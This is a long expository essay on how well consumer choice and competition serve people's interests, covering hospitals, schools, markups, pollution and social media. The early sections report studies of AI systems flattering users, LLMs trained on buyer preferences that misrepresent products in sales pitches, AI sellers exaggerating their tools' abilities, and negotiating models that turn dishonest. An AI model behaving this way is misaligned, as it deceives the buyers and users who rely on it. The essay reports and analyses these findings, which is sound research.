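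The evidence that people prefer flattery is thus stronger than the evidence that it harms them much. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers posts by users who found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless once they noticed that it would validate any position, and by others who valued the validation and said it helped their mental health. A market could in principle serve both groups with different products, as Mises said markets do for readers of poetry. But a developer that trains one model on everyone's ratings will tend to give everyone what the majority likes.

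### Training models to win customers

Language models also write sales pitches, and sellers can train them on what buyers choose. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how such training affects honesty. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on competitors who give up something they value to gain an edge.

El and Zou had two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, write pitches for 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred and why. Another language model played each customer, using a different invented biography for each. El and Zou trained the models on the winning pitches, and in one version also on the customers' comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 other products and used a further AI model to check whether the pitches misrepresented the products.

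After training with the customers' comments, Llama won 55.9% of contests against its untrained version. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a 14% increase, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not say.

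El and Zou's summary reports a 14% increase in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The deception also cannot explain much of the sales gain. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more out of 1,024, which is far too few to raise the share of wins by six percentage points. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that appealed to buyers and that the check did not flag as misleading.

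That still counts against consumer choice, because both pitches in a contest described the same product, so the more successful one offered buyers nothing extra except, perhaps, a clearer description. Like the new packaging in the earlier example, training raised the product's perceived value without changing its true value. For Qwen, training hardly raised sales, but misrepresentation still rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%.

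Other results were less consistent. The share of social media posts containing disinformation almost tripled for Qwen, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell for Llama. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated customers defined by age, income and education instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales increased again, by 18% on average, but disinformation in election messages did not. The simulated customers never received the products. Real buyers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that returns and reviews might reduce the dishonesty.

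Exaggeration by sellers does not always mislead buyers into choosing worse products. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied five production AI models that sold software tools to other AI agents. They told the sellers only to get chosen more often, and did not train them on sales. All five models began to exaggerate, even listing data that their tools returned for fewer than half of the targets. Some models made about ten times as many claims that contradicted their own evidence as others did. But with four of the five models as sellers, buyers kept choosing capable tools and completed their tasks as well as before.

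Dishonesty can also take forms that a check on wording would miss. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with each other when one side knew more. The better-informed side became systematically dishonest, and the other was mildly credulous. The language stayed bland, but the offers went past the point where the other side should have walked away.

### Which purchases reveal people's interests

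The usual answer to all these problems is that people who buy repeatedly can learn from their mistakes. When Gabaix and Laibson added learning to their model, repetition helped only if people learned fast enough.

Suppose a bank hides a charge of 20 that customers can avoid with effort worth 5, and the charge comes up ten times over the life of an account. If naive customers learn to avoid it after paying once, the bank collects at most 20 from each of them, so it can make its accounts at most 20 cheaper. An alert customer spends effort worth 50 on avoiding the charge ten times, so an honest bank offers a better deal and can advertise that. Now suppose that half of all customers are naive and learn only after eight payments. The bank collects 160 from each of them, enough to make every account 80 cheaper. Alert customers still spend only 50 on avoiding the charge, so they stay, and the bank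 can keep hiding it.

There is some evidence that consumers learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study that found that customers pay less in bank fees the longer they have had their accounts. But new customers keep arriving, existing ones forget, and banks invent new fees.

Choice is most informative about what is good for people when they buy something often and can judge it soon afterwards without help, as with bread, coffee and haircuts. It is much less informative for a pension, or for a medicine whose users cannot tell whether they would have recovered without it.

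Buyers can select only for what they notice, and they may notice some qualities of a product but not others, so it is more accurate to sort qualities than products. A programmer soon finds out whether a chatbot's code runs, but someone whose side it takes in a quarrel with a friend may never learn that the friend would have accepted an apology. The same model can therefore get better at writing code and worse at advising on quarrels while its sales rise.

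Phones are an exception to the rule about frequent purchases. People use them many times a day and know the apps well, but experience does not remove temptation. For such products, the choices people make in advance are better evidence of their interests than the choices they make in the moment. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues use advance choices to distinguish entertaining features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to restrict it. Both kinds increase the time people spend on a platform, so a company that selects features by time spent will keep both.

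## Market power and whether better sellers win

Even when buyers judge products well, the market improves only if their judgement determines which sellers grow and which close. To test whether it does, economists have to measure how good a seller is separately from its earnings, but most business records show only earnings.

### Why factories close

Two hypothetical bakeries have the same staff, ovens and flour. One bakes 1,000 loaves a day and sells them at $2, while the other bakes 800 and sells them at $3. The second looks more productive because it takes in $2,400 against the first one's $2,000, but it makes fewer loaves from the same inputs. If it outlasts the first, a researcher who sees only revenue may attribute its survival to efficient baking when the real cause was its higher price.

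Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying goods that differ little between producers, such as concrete, cardboard boxes and ice, for which the US manufacturing census records quantities as well as revenue. They measured a plant's physical productivity as the quantity it makes from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials, and its revenue productivity as that figure multiplied by its price. Physically efficient plants tend to charge less, whereas plants with high revenue productivity tend to charge more. Earlier studies linked survival to revenue productivity, which mixes efficiency with demand, so they understated the effect of both on survival.

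Demand was harder to measure because a plant with eager customers can raise its price and still sell a lot, so a simple comparison of prices and sales would suggest that high prices attract buyers. Foster and colleagues therefore used only the price differences that came from physical productivity, since an efficient plant can afford to charge less however eager its customers are. They estimated how much buyers care about price from how sales responded to those differences. They then counted any sales beyond the amount predicted from a plant's price as that plant's own demand.

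Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, and demand mattered more. *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016) covers ten such products. Plants that would close before the next five-yearly census were about 2% less efficient than plants at least 15 years old, and would have sold about 45% less at the same price. Demand varies more across plants than efficiency does, but the demand gap was still larger when measured in standard deviations, at 0.4 compared with 0.07 for efficiency.

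So these markets select for profit, as the theory predicts, and profit depends heavily on having customers. Whether this is good for customers depends on why they buy from a particular seller. One bag of ice is as good as another, so a plant that sells more at the same price must have some other advantage. That advantage may be prompt delivery, which customers value, or being the only plant nearby, and the demand measure counts both.

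Demand also takes a long time to build. New plants are slightly more efficient than old ones, yet at the same price a new plant sells only 41% as much as an old one. After five to nine years it sells 62% as much, and after 10 to 14 years, 68%. According to the model Foster and colleagues fitted to the data, plants win most of these customers through their own past sales, so a new plant benefits from charging less now to attract more buyers later. A parent company helps too. Compared with an old plant that belongs to a larger firm, a new plant sells 51% less if it stands alone and 36% less if it also belongs to a larger firm.

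This gives established sellers an advantage unrelated to making a better product. A newcomer with lower costs may run out of money before enough customers find it, much as the efficient entrant in Blume and Easley's model can lose its capital. But a new plant can survive low demand. New plants that survived had even fewer customers, at a given price, than the average plant that was about to close.

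### Hospitals that save more lives

Economists have long suspected that health care rewards good sellers even less than other industries do, because patients find it hard to judge a hospital, insurers pay the bill, and someone having a heart attack has no time to shop around. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, tested this on patients aged 66 and over with Medicare, the American public insurance for older people.

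The main measure of quality was the share of heart attack patients still alive 30 days after admission, adjusted for how ill they were when they arrived. On average, a hospital with a survival rate one percentage point higher than another in the same region had 17% more heart attack patients, and its patient numbers grew 1.5 percentage points faster over the next two years. Hospitals that followed treatment guidelines more closely, or had fewer patients return within a month, also tended to be larger and grow faster.

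This might happen even if patients didn't choose hospitals for their quality. Hospitals that treat more patients may get better through practice, or the best hospitals may be in growing towns. To check, Chandra and colleagues compared patients who came through the emergency department with patients who transferred from another hospital, who had more time and advice. About half of the emergency patients with heart attacks went to their nearest hospital, compared with 3% of the transfer patients. Hospitals with survival one percentage point higher had 14% more emergency patients and 43% more transfer patients. They also grew 7.3 percentage points more in transfer patients, while their extra growth in emergency patients was too small to distinguish from zero. If practice alone explained the pattern, quality would not be so much more strongly related to patient numbers among the patients with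 the most choice.

Thirty-day survival after a heart attack rose by 3.9 percentage points between 1996 and 2008. Chandra and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the gain to hospitals getting better and about a quarter to changes in where patients went. Most of that quarter came from hospitals that improved and gained patients at the same time, and most of the rest came from good hospitals entering the data and poor ones leaving it. Hardly any came from patients moving to hospitals that were already good in 1996.

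Heart attack patients and their doctors do not seem to choose hospitals for comfort. Hospitals whose patients were more satisfied, for instance because the rooms were quiet and the nurses communicated well, had about 27% fewer heart attack patients for each standard deviation of satisfaction. People seeking emotional advice, by contrast, may prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

Patients did not penalise waste either. When two hospitals had the same survival rate, the one that used more resources lost no patients and, if anything, attracted a few more. Medicare patients have reason to care about the value of their treatment, but taxpayers bear most of its cost. In 2015 Medicare began to penalise hospitals for high spending per patient, in effect using a rule to apply pressure that patients do not.

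### Schools that enrol better pupils

Schools are also hard to judge, because pupils' results depend partly on what they could do before they arrived. Suppose the average score rises from 80 to 82 while pupils are at one school, and from 60 to 70 at another. A parent who sees only the final scores will prefer the first school, although scores rose five times as much at the second.

*Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 250,000 applicants to New York City high schools. Each family ranks up to 12 programmes, and a computer matches pupils with places. Families that list fewer than 12 cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. More than 70% of families list fewer than 12, so the rankings are good evidence of what families want.

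The researchers divided each school's average results into effectiveness, which is what the school adds to a pupil's results, and peer quality, which is the part that comes from who enrols. To separate the two, they adjusted for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, and for differences in ability or ambition that families' rankings of schools might reveal. Some schools had admitted pupils by lottery, which gave the researchers results from a random experiment that agreed reasonably well with their estimates.

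Popular schools were more effective on average. An increase of one standard deviation in effectiveness was associated with an increase of 0.24 in popularity, and the same increase in peer quality with an increase of 0.42. But when the researchers compared schools with similar pupils, the more effective ones were no more popular, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase above about 0.06. The result was much the same for graduation and college attendance, and for families of every income, ethnic group and level of prior achievement. Parents did prefer schools with less violence and more highly qualified teachers, but accounting for these preferences did not change the result.

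Children lose a good deal when families don't rank schools by effectiveness. The average family's first choice would raise a pupil's maths score by 0.07 standard deviations relative to the average school. If families ranked schools by effectiveness, their first choice would raise it by 0.43, and pupils would gain a further 0.2 from attending schools that suited them better. These are the gains one child could expect if other families' choices stayed the same. If all families changed their rankings, the mix of pupils at each school would change, and perhaps the schools' effects too.

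Schools also have the wrong incentive, because recruiting stronger pupils attracts more applicants and teaching the same pupils better does not. In the two years after 2003, the share of programmes that selected all their pupils on grades, tests or similar criteria rose from 36.8% to 40.3%. Beacon High School in Manhattan, which had filled half its places by lottery, switched to choosing pupils by test results, an interview and a portfolio of essays. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because schools may have had other reasons to become selective.

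### Why patients and parents differ

The contrast comes partly from how the researchers framed their tests. Better hospitals attract more patients, and better schools attract more applicants. The link for schools disappeared only after the researchers accounted for who the pupils were, a visible feature that goes with effectiveness. Chandra and colleagues could not tell whether patients respond to survival rates themselves or to something that accompanies them, such as a well-equipped cardiac laboratory. Either way, patients end up in better hospitals. But if the laboratory attracts them, a hospital might gain more by building one than by preventing errors on the ward.

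Choosing a hospital also differs from choosing a school. A doctor often arranges a hospital transfer, and doctors hear which hospitals have more deaths, while most families choose a school without such an adviser. Heart patients also have little reason to care who else is on the ward, but many parents want able classmates for their child regardless of the effect on exam results. Choosing a school by peer quality isn't a mistake for these parents, but it can't raise average peer quality across schools, because each able classmate who joins one school leaves another.

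Published information probably contributed as well. During the period Chandra and colleagues studied, Medicare began publishing comparisons of hospitals, adjusted for how ill their patients were, and patients' choices became more closely aligned with survival. New York's school reports listed pass rates and graduation rates but did not show how much pupils' scores had grown. Parents could reasonably judge a school's effectiveness by its pupils, since good pupils and good teaching tended to go together. Between 2003 and 2007, when parents had only experience to learn from, demand did not shift towards effective schools. New York later added measures of growth to its reports, and if lack of information was the main problem, demand should have shifted towards effective schools since then.

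### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity funds provide another test because they want profit more keenly than most owners do. They buy companies, often largely with borrowed money, and try to sell them at a higher price within several years. They can be expected to improve what matters to customers when customers can see it, and to cut it when customers can't.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought. The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so comparing raw death rates would understate any harm. Families usually choose a home nearby, so the researchers compared similar patients who lived closer to a private equity home with those who lived closer to another home. For short-stay Medicare patients, going to a home owned by private equity raised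 the risk of death by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

The result applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance, and may not hold for others. Huang and Bowblis (2019), in *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality*, found no decline in quality for long-stay residents in Ohio. Families of long-stay residents have months to notice neglect, while a patient recovering from an operation may leave or die within weeks.

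Competition seems to affect how private equity owners run nursing homes. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2020), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, found that after a purchase, homes with many nearby rivals tended to increase staffing, while homes with few rivals reduced it. A stronger profit motive therefore helped or harmed residents depending on whether they had other homes to choose from.

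### How a worse product keeps its customers

Economists measure market power by the markup, which is the price divided by the cost of making one more unit:

μ = *p*/*c*.

Something that costs 6 to make and sells for 9 has a markup of 1.5. Under perfect competition the markup would be 1. A seller may be able to charge more because its product is unusually good, so a high markup does not by itself mean buyers are getting a bad deal. But sellers can also keep markups high by colluding, possibly through pricing algorithms, or by making it hard for customers to leave.

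Switching costs are the money, time and trouble it takes a customer to change supplier. Suppose two firms sell software for storing a small business's accounts. Each product costs 6 a year to supply, but the old one is worth 10 a year to its users and the new one 12. If users could switch freely, the new product would win. Its maker could charge 7 and leave users 5 better off, while the old product's maker could leave them at most 4 better off without selling at a loss.

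Now suppose the old firm doesn't let users export their records, and copying them by hand is as bad for a user as losing 5. Even if the new firm charges only its cost of 6, a user who looks one year ahead gains just 12 − 6 − 5 = 1 by moving. The old firm can therefore keep that user at any price up to 9. Users never do the copying, because the prospect of it keeps them from moving. At a price of 9, the old firm earns 3 a year per user on a product that adds 4 to welfare, while the product that would add 6 has no customers.

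The old firm has less hold over users who look further ahead, because they bear the trouble of moving only once. It must cut its price to 6.5 to keep users who look two years ahead, and it can't keep those who look three years ahead without making a loss. This assumes that the new firm will keep charging 6, which users may doubt, since it could raise its price once their records are in its own format. A rule that requires an export button immediately solves the problem of lock-in at both firms.

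Firms that expect to keep their customers also compete hard to win them. They may sell below cost to new customers and recover the money later, so the early discount offsets some of the later markup. But the discount goes to first-time buyers, and the firm that can afford the largest one doesn't necessarily have the best product.

### Why people stay with Google

Google handles most web searches, although people can easily switch to Bing. They may use Google because it is better, because they are used to it, or because it came with their browser. In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

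In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users to measure how much each reason matters. They required some Google users to choose a search engine. This made switching almost effortless, yet Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the trouble of switching explains little of Google's lead.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and 33% preferred to keep using it at the end. They had underrated a product they rarely used. For a third group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many people did not change it back, although doing so would have taken only moments. Allcott and colleagues attributed this to inattention, because hardly anyone chose Bing when asked directly.

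They then used a model to estimate what would happen if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort. Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points, and users would gain about $6 each per year. Google would still be well ahead, so most of its users seem to prefer it on its merits. The $6 estimate assumes that neither search engine changes. Google might improve if it had more reason to fear losing users, and those improvements could matter more than the gain from people switching to whichever existing search engine suits them better.

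The experiment also casts doubt on a popular remedy that European regulators have required, screens that ask people to pick a search engine. A similar treatment in the experiment led 1.1% of users to switch. People learned that they liked Bing by using it, and a list of names can't give them that experience. New factories have the same difficulty winning customers from old ones.

### The dispute over rising markups

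De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The typical firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups increased and firms with high markups took sales from other firms.

Company accounts do not show the cost of one more unit, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred it from the costs that vary with output. Suppose a firm spends 60 of every 100 in revenue on such inputs, and using 1% more of them raises output by 0.85%. Its markup is then 0.85 × 100/60, or about 1.42. The result depends on which costs count as variable. Suppose the firm also spends 20 on marketing and management, and these costs grow with sales too. Its variable costs are then 80, and even if 1% more of all these inputs raises output by 0.95%, the markup is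 only about 1.19. In *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?* (2018), Traina counted these expenses as variable costs and found that markups had risen only modestly.

Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) raised a deeper objection in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*. The method requires an estimate of how physical output responds to inputs, but company accounts record revenue. If a researcher uses the response of revenue instead, the result contains no information about the markup. This is the same problem as in the bakery example, and the census figures that solved it for concrete and ice do not exist for most of the economy.

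De Loecker and colleagues estimate that profits rose from about 1% of sales to about 8% over the same period. If overhead costs alone had pushed up markups, profits would have stayed low. But these estimates depend on how they value firms' capital, which is also disputed.

Studies of single industries avoid some of these difficulties because they have data on prices and quantities, although they must assume how firms set prices. Their results differ. Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu (2024), in *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry*, found that markups on cars fell between 1980 and 2018, as imports increased competition. Prices rose, but quality rose more, and buyers received a growing share of the gains. Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2025), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, found that markups on American packaged consumer goods rose by about 30%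 between 2006 and 2019. Costs had fallen, and firms were able to keep the savings because shoppers had become less sensitive to price.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that markups have risen in some markets, though certainly not all, and probably by less than the headline figure. It does not settle whether the firms that grew deserved to. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that when buyers can compare sellers more easily, the most productive firms win more of the market. These firms also tend to have high markups, so the average markup can rise because competition is working.

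Estimates of the harm vary even more. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at about 0.1% of national income. Baqaee and Farhi estimated in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020) that removing all markups would raise the economy's productivity by about 15%. The estimates differ mainly because markups vary from firm to firm, which distorts choices between products. Suppose two products each cost 6 to make, and one sells for 9 and the other for 6.60. A buyer who thinks the first is worth 2 more will still choose the second because it is 2.40 cheaper, so the firm with the higher markup sells too little.

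The economy can therefore become more efficient when such firms grow, even though average markups rise. Baqaee and Farhi attribute about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 to shifts of this kind. Their 15% figure relies on the kind of markup estimates that critics dispute, and no government could remove every markup. It therefore suggests that Harberger's figure was far too low, rather than showing a gain that policy could achieve. It also leaves out the money that high prices move from buyers to shareholders.

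### When monopoly profit pays for innovation

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought such calculations missed the main benefit of capitalism. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which destroy old firms instead of trimming their margins. He called this process creative destruction. The prospect of large temporary profits encourages people to attempt it, and a market that removed every markup would remove that incentive.

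Suppose a medicine costs 100 to develop and 1 per patient to make, and 50 patients each value it at 6. Developing it would add 150 to welfare. If rivals could copy it at once, competition would push the price down to 1 and the developer would lose the whole 100, so nobody would develop it. With a patent, the firm could charge 4 and earn 150 above production costs, enough to cover development and leave a profit of 50, while patients would still gain 2 each. After the patent expires, patients would pay 1 and gain 5 each.

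The argument that high profits encourage innovation is strongest where products are expensive to develop and cheap to copy, as with medicines. It also depends on those profits being temporary. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the gains from their innovations suggests that they usually have been. When a firm keeps its customers by refusing to export their records, society gets no innovation in return for the firm's profit.

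A monopolist may also have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that if a firm already earns 10 and could earn 12 with a better product, it gains only 2 from inventing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 12. The monopolist can gain more by preventing the invention than by making it. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that drug companies were less likely to continue developing a medicine they had bought if it would compete with one of their own. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were intended to eliminate a future competitor.

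Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that British firms innovated most, as measured by patents, at intermediate levels of competition. More competition encourages firms that are level with their rivals to innovate to get ahead. But firms that have fallen behind may give up if competition leaves them little to gain from catching up.

A 1956 legal settlement showed how much innovation depends on newcomers being able to reach customers. It required Bell, the American telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that other companies, many of them young and small, then produced a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's. There was no such increase in telephone equipment. Bell bought its equipment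 from its own subsidiary, so a rival with a better telephone exchange had almost no one to sell it to.

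## Costs to others and unequal purchasing power

Even buyers who judge every product correctly and can choose among many sellers may pick the product that does less good, because each considers only the effects on themselves. Suppose a unit of electricity is worth 8 cents to every household. A clean plant sells it at cost for 7 cents, while a dirty plant sells it at cost for 6 cents but does 3 cents' worth of harm to people's health per unit. A household gains 1 cent per unit from clean power and 2 cents from dirty power, so it buys dirty power.

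If a million households share the same air, one household's purchases hardly affect what it breathes. But when they all buy dirty power, the smoke costs each of them 3 cents per unit and leaves them 1 cent worse off than with no electricity, whereas clean power would have left them 1 cent better off. A household that switched alone would pay an extra cent and breathe about the same smoke, so none of them is making a mistake by buying dirty power, and the clean plant closes.

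### What dirty air costs

*Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimated the damage from each American industry's air pollution in 2002 and compared it with the industry's value added, which is the market value of its output minus what it pays other firms for materials and services.

The harm pollution does to other people has no market price, so one study calculated one. Its computer model began with all the emissions recorded for 2002, traced how wind and chemical reactions spread and changed the pollutants, and estimated the resulting deaths, illnesses, lost crops and other damage in each county. The study then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran the model again. It used the increase in damage as the price of a ton from that source. It did this for six pollutants and 10,000 sources, multiplied each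 price by the tons emitted, and added up the results by industry.

Most of the damage consists of early deaths, so the totals depend heavily on the dollar value placed on a death. Economists usually infer this value from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $600 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. Muller and colleagues converted the $6 million figure into about $265,000 for each year of life lost. With later years discounted at 3% a year, the death of someone with ten years left to live is valued at roughly $2.3 million.

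The damage came to $184 billion. Conversable Economist's *Costs of Air Pollution in the U.S* (2011) puts GDP that year at about $10.5 trillion, so the damage was a little under 2% of it. In seven industries, the damage was greater than the value added:

| Industry | Damage divided by value added | Damage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.1 | 1.8 |
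| Sewage treatment | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.2 | 53.4 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Marinas | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The American Economic Review's *Executive Summary* of the study points out that the country would not necessarily be better off without these industries. Value added leaves out consumer surplus, and most people would pay far more than their current bill to keep their electricity. The study also did not count the water pollution that sewage plants prevent.

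The figures do show that these industries polluted too much. A well-informed household uses electricity until the last unit is worth only its price, and competition pushes that price down to the cost of production. The last unit therefore adds

*p* − *p* − *x* = −*x*

to welfare, which is a loss equal to the harm. For coal power the harm was 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, when households paid an average of 8.4 cents for electricity. Most of it came from sulphur dioxide, which plants could have reduced without ceasing to generate power. Muller and colleagues calculate that an efficient limit on sulphur would have cut the damage by about $30 billion a year and raised the cost of controlling pollution only slightly.

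The ranking of industries is more reliable than the totals. If preventing a death is valued at $2 million instead of $6 million, the damage from coal power falls to 0.8 times its value added, and only incinerators, oil-fired power and sewage plants still cause damage greater than their value added. If every death is valued at $6 million regardless of age, the figure for coal rises to 5.6. The order of the industries hardly changes in either case.

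Later estimates show that the damage has fallen. Muller found that it dropped from 7% of value added in 1999 to 2% in 2011. A Stanford summary reports that it fell 20% in six years, to $790 billion in 2014, or about 5% of GDP. These levels can't be compared with each other or with the $184 billion, because such totals depend so much on the method, but both sources show a decline. Stricter limits and cheap natural gas, which displaced coal, probably contributed more to it than customers who chose cleaner power.

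*Recent Increases in Air Pollution* (Clay and Muller, 2019) found that fine particles in the air fell by 24.2% between 2009 and 2016, then rose by 5.5% over the next two years. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the rise caused about 9,700 additional early deaths, at a cost of $89 billion.

### Paying the polluter to stop

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can sometimes deal with external costs by bargaining. Suppose a factory's waste costs a hotel downstream 100 a year, and a filter would cost the factory 40. If the hotel has a legal right to clean water, the factory will install the filter, because the hotel would want at least 100 to put up with the waste. If the factory has a right to pollute, the hotel can offer it, say, 70 to install the filter, and both will gain. The filter goes in either way, and the law affects only who pays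 for it. If the filter cost 100 and the waste did only 40 of damage, the factory would go on polluting whichever side had the legal right, and that would be the better outcome.

When such a bargain works, the harm becomes part of the factory's costs, so cleaner products gain an advantage even if customers' preferences stay the same. American Electric Power made such a bargain in 2002, when it agreed to pay about $20 million for most of Cheshire, an Ohio village next to one of its coal plants, after residents complained about clouds of sulphurous gas.

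But Cheshire had only about 220 residents, who all knew where the gas came from. Sulphur dioxide also drifts over several states and turns into fine particles on the way, and the people who breathe them cannot tell which plant is responsible. They have little reason to contribute to a bargain, either. If 100,000 households lose $1 each from pollution that a $40,000 filter would prevent, 40 cents from each would pay for it. But a household that gives nothing gets the same clean air, so they will probably not raise enough.

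Coase knew that bargaining was often too costly. He wanted economists to compare the available remedies, including doing nothing, instead of assuming that a government would choose the right tax. His argument is strongest when a few people can identify each other and reach an enforceable agreement. It is weaker for air pollution, which usually involves many people who cannot easily do either.

### Apps that users would pay to abolish

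Consumers' choices can also harm others by leaving them out. A student who stays off the app her friends use to make plans misses out, and she misses out on more as more friends join.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that a selected student could take part only if the payment was at least what they had asked for. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university were also offered money to deactivate. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and having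 every participating student, including themselves, deactivate. The researchers varied the money on offer to measure how strongly each student preferred one option over the other.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
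| Share willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Consumer surplus is usually measured by the payment a person would need to quit alone, and by that measure TikTok appears to benefit its users. But this compares using TikTok with being the only one without it. If a campus with no TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −24 when everyone uses the app and would fall another 55, to −79, by quitting alone. Using TikTok is therefore the right choice for each student, even though the average user would prefer that nobody on campus had it.

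This affects earlier estimates of the value of Facebook and other free services, which also rely on what people would accept to quit alone. People may demand a large sum because they enjoy the service or because they dread being left out. The difference matters less for products that people use on their own. Bursztyn and colleagues found that only 5% of respondents preferred a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

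The dollar amounts are less certain than the general pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and Instagram users who refused were less likely to want a world without Instagram than those who agreed (39% against 57%). The mass deactivation required recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never achieved. On average, Instagram users thought the deactivation had a 45% chance of happening. The median Instagram user preferred, by about $10, that the platform exist. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for their campus to quit, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok.

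The students' answers also suggest that an agreement to quit would be hard to keep. Users still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when others had been asked to leave too, perhaps because they would enjoy being among the few who still knew the latest trends. Each student might therefore agree that everyone should quit but still be tempted to return.

A platform can exploit this by making things worse for people who don't use it. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and that X does not show them full threads. Such features can attract users without improving the product for them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look for these features. They also discuss voluntary agreements to take breaks together, but acknowledge that many people may not adopt the idea. Some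 of the researchers have a financial interest in it because they founded Nomo, a company that organises such breaks.

### Neighbours' incomes and neighbours' cars

Status goods may work similarly, since one person's handbag makes another's less impressive. In a survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who owned a luxury brand would rather live in a world without it, as would 69% of those who owned none. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. But these questions were hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to give anything up when they answered.

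Data on happiness are a better test of whether other people's consumption hurts. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer matched Americans' self-reported happiness with average earnings where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. The data followed the same people over time, and Luttmer concluded that the result was not merely due to less happy people choosing to live in richer areas.

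Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Reference Income & Well-Being*, an analysis of 2.1 million Gallup interviews, compared how people rated their lives in the richest and poorest tenths of US counties. Middle earners rated their lives 0.13 points lower in the richest counties. Low earners rated theirs slightly higher there, and high earners' ratings hardly differed. This comparison is rough, because richer counties differ in many other ways and people may not compare themselves with everyone in their county.

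A Dutch lottery comes closer to an experiment, because it draws a postcode at random and gives ticket holders there cash and a new BMW. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that, among people without tickets, those who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than the others but did not report being less happy. So the evidence that people copy their neighbours' purchases is stronger than the evidence that those purchases make them unhappy. Status may explain much of what people buy without causing losses as large as those from air pollution.

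### When the smaller benefit attracts the larger bid

Muller and colleagues gave a year of life the same value whether the victim was rich or poor, but in markets its value depends on what people can pay. Ability to pay also affects who suffers from pollution, since people with little money often live where the air is worse, even though they buy fewer of the goods that pollute it. Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services*, found that Black Americans breathe 56% more pollution than their own consumption causes and Hispanic Americans 63% more, while white Americans breathe 17% less.

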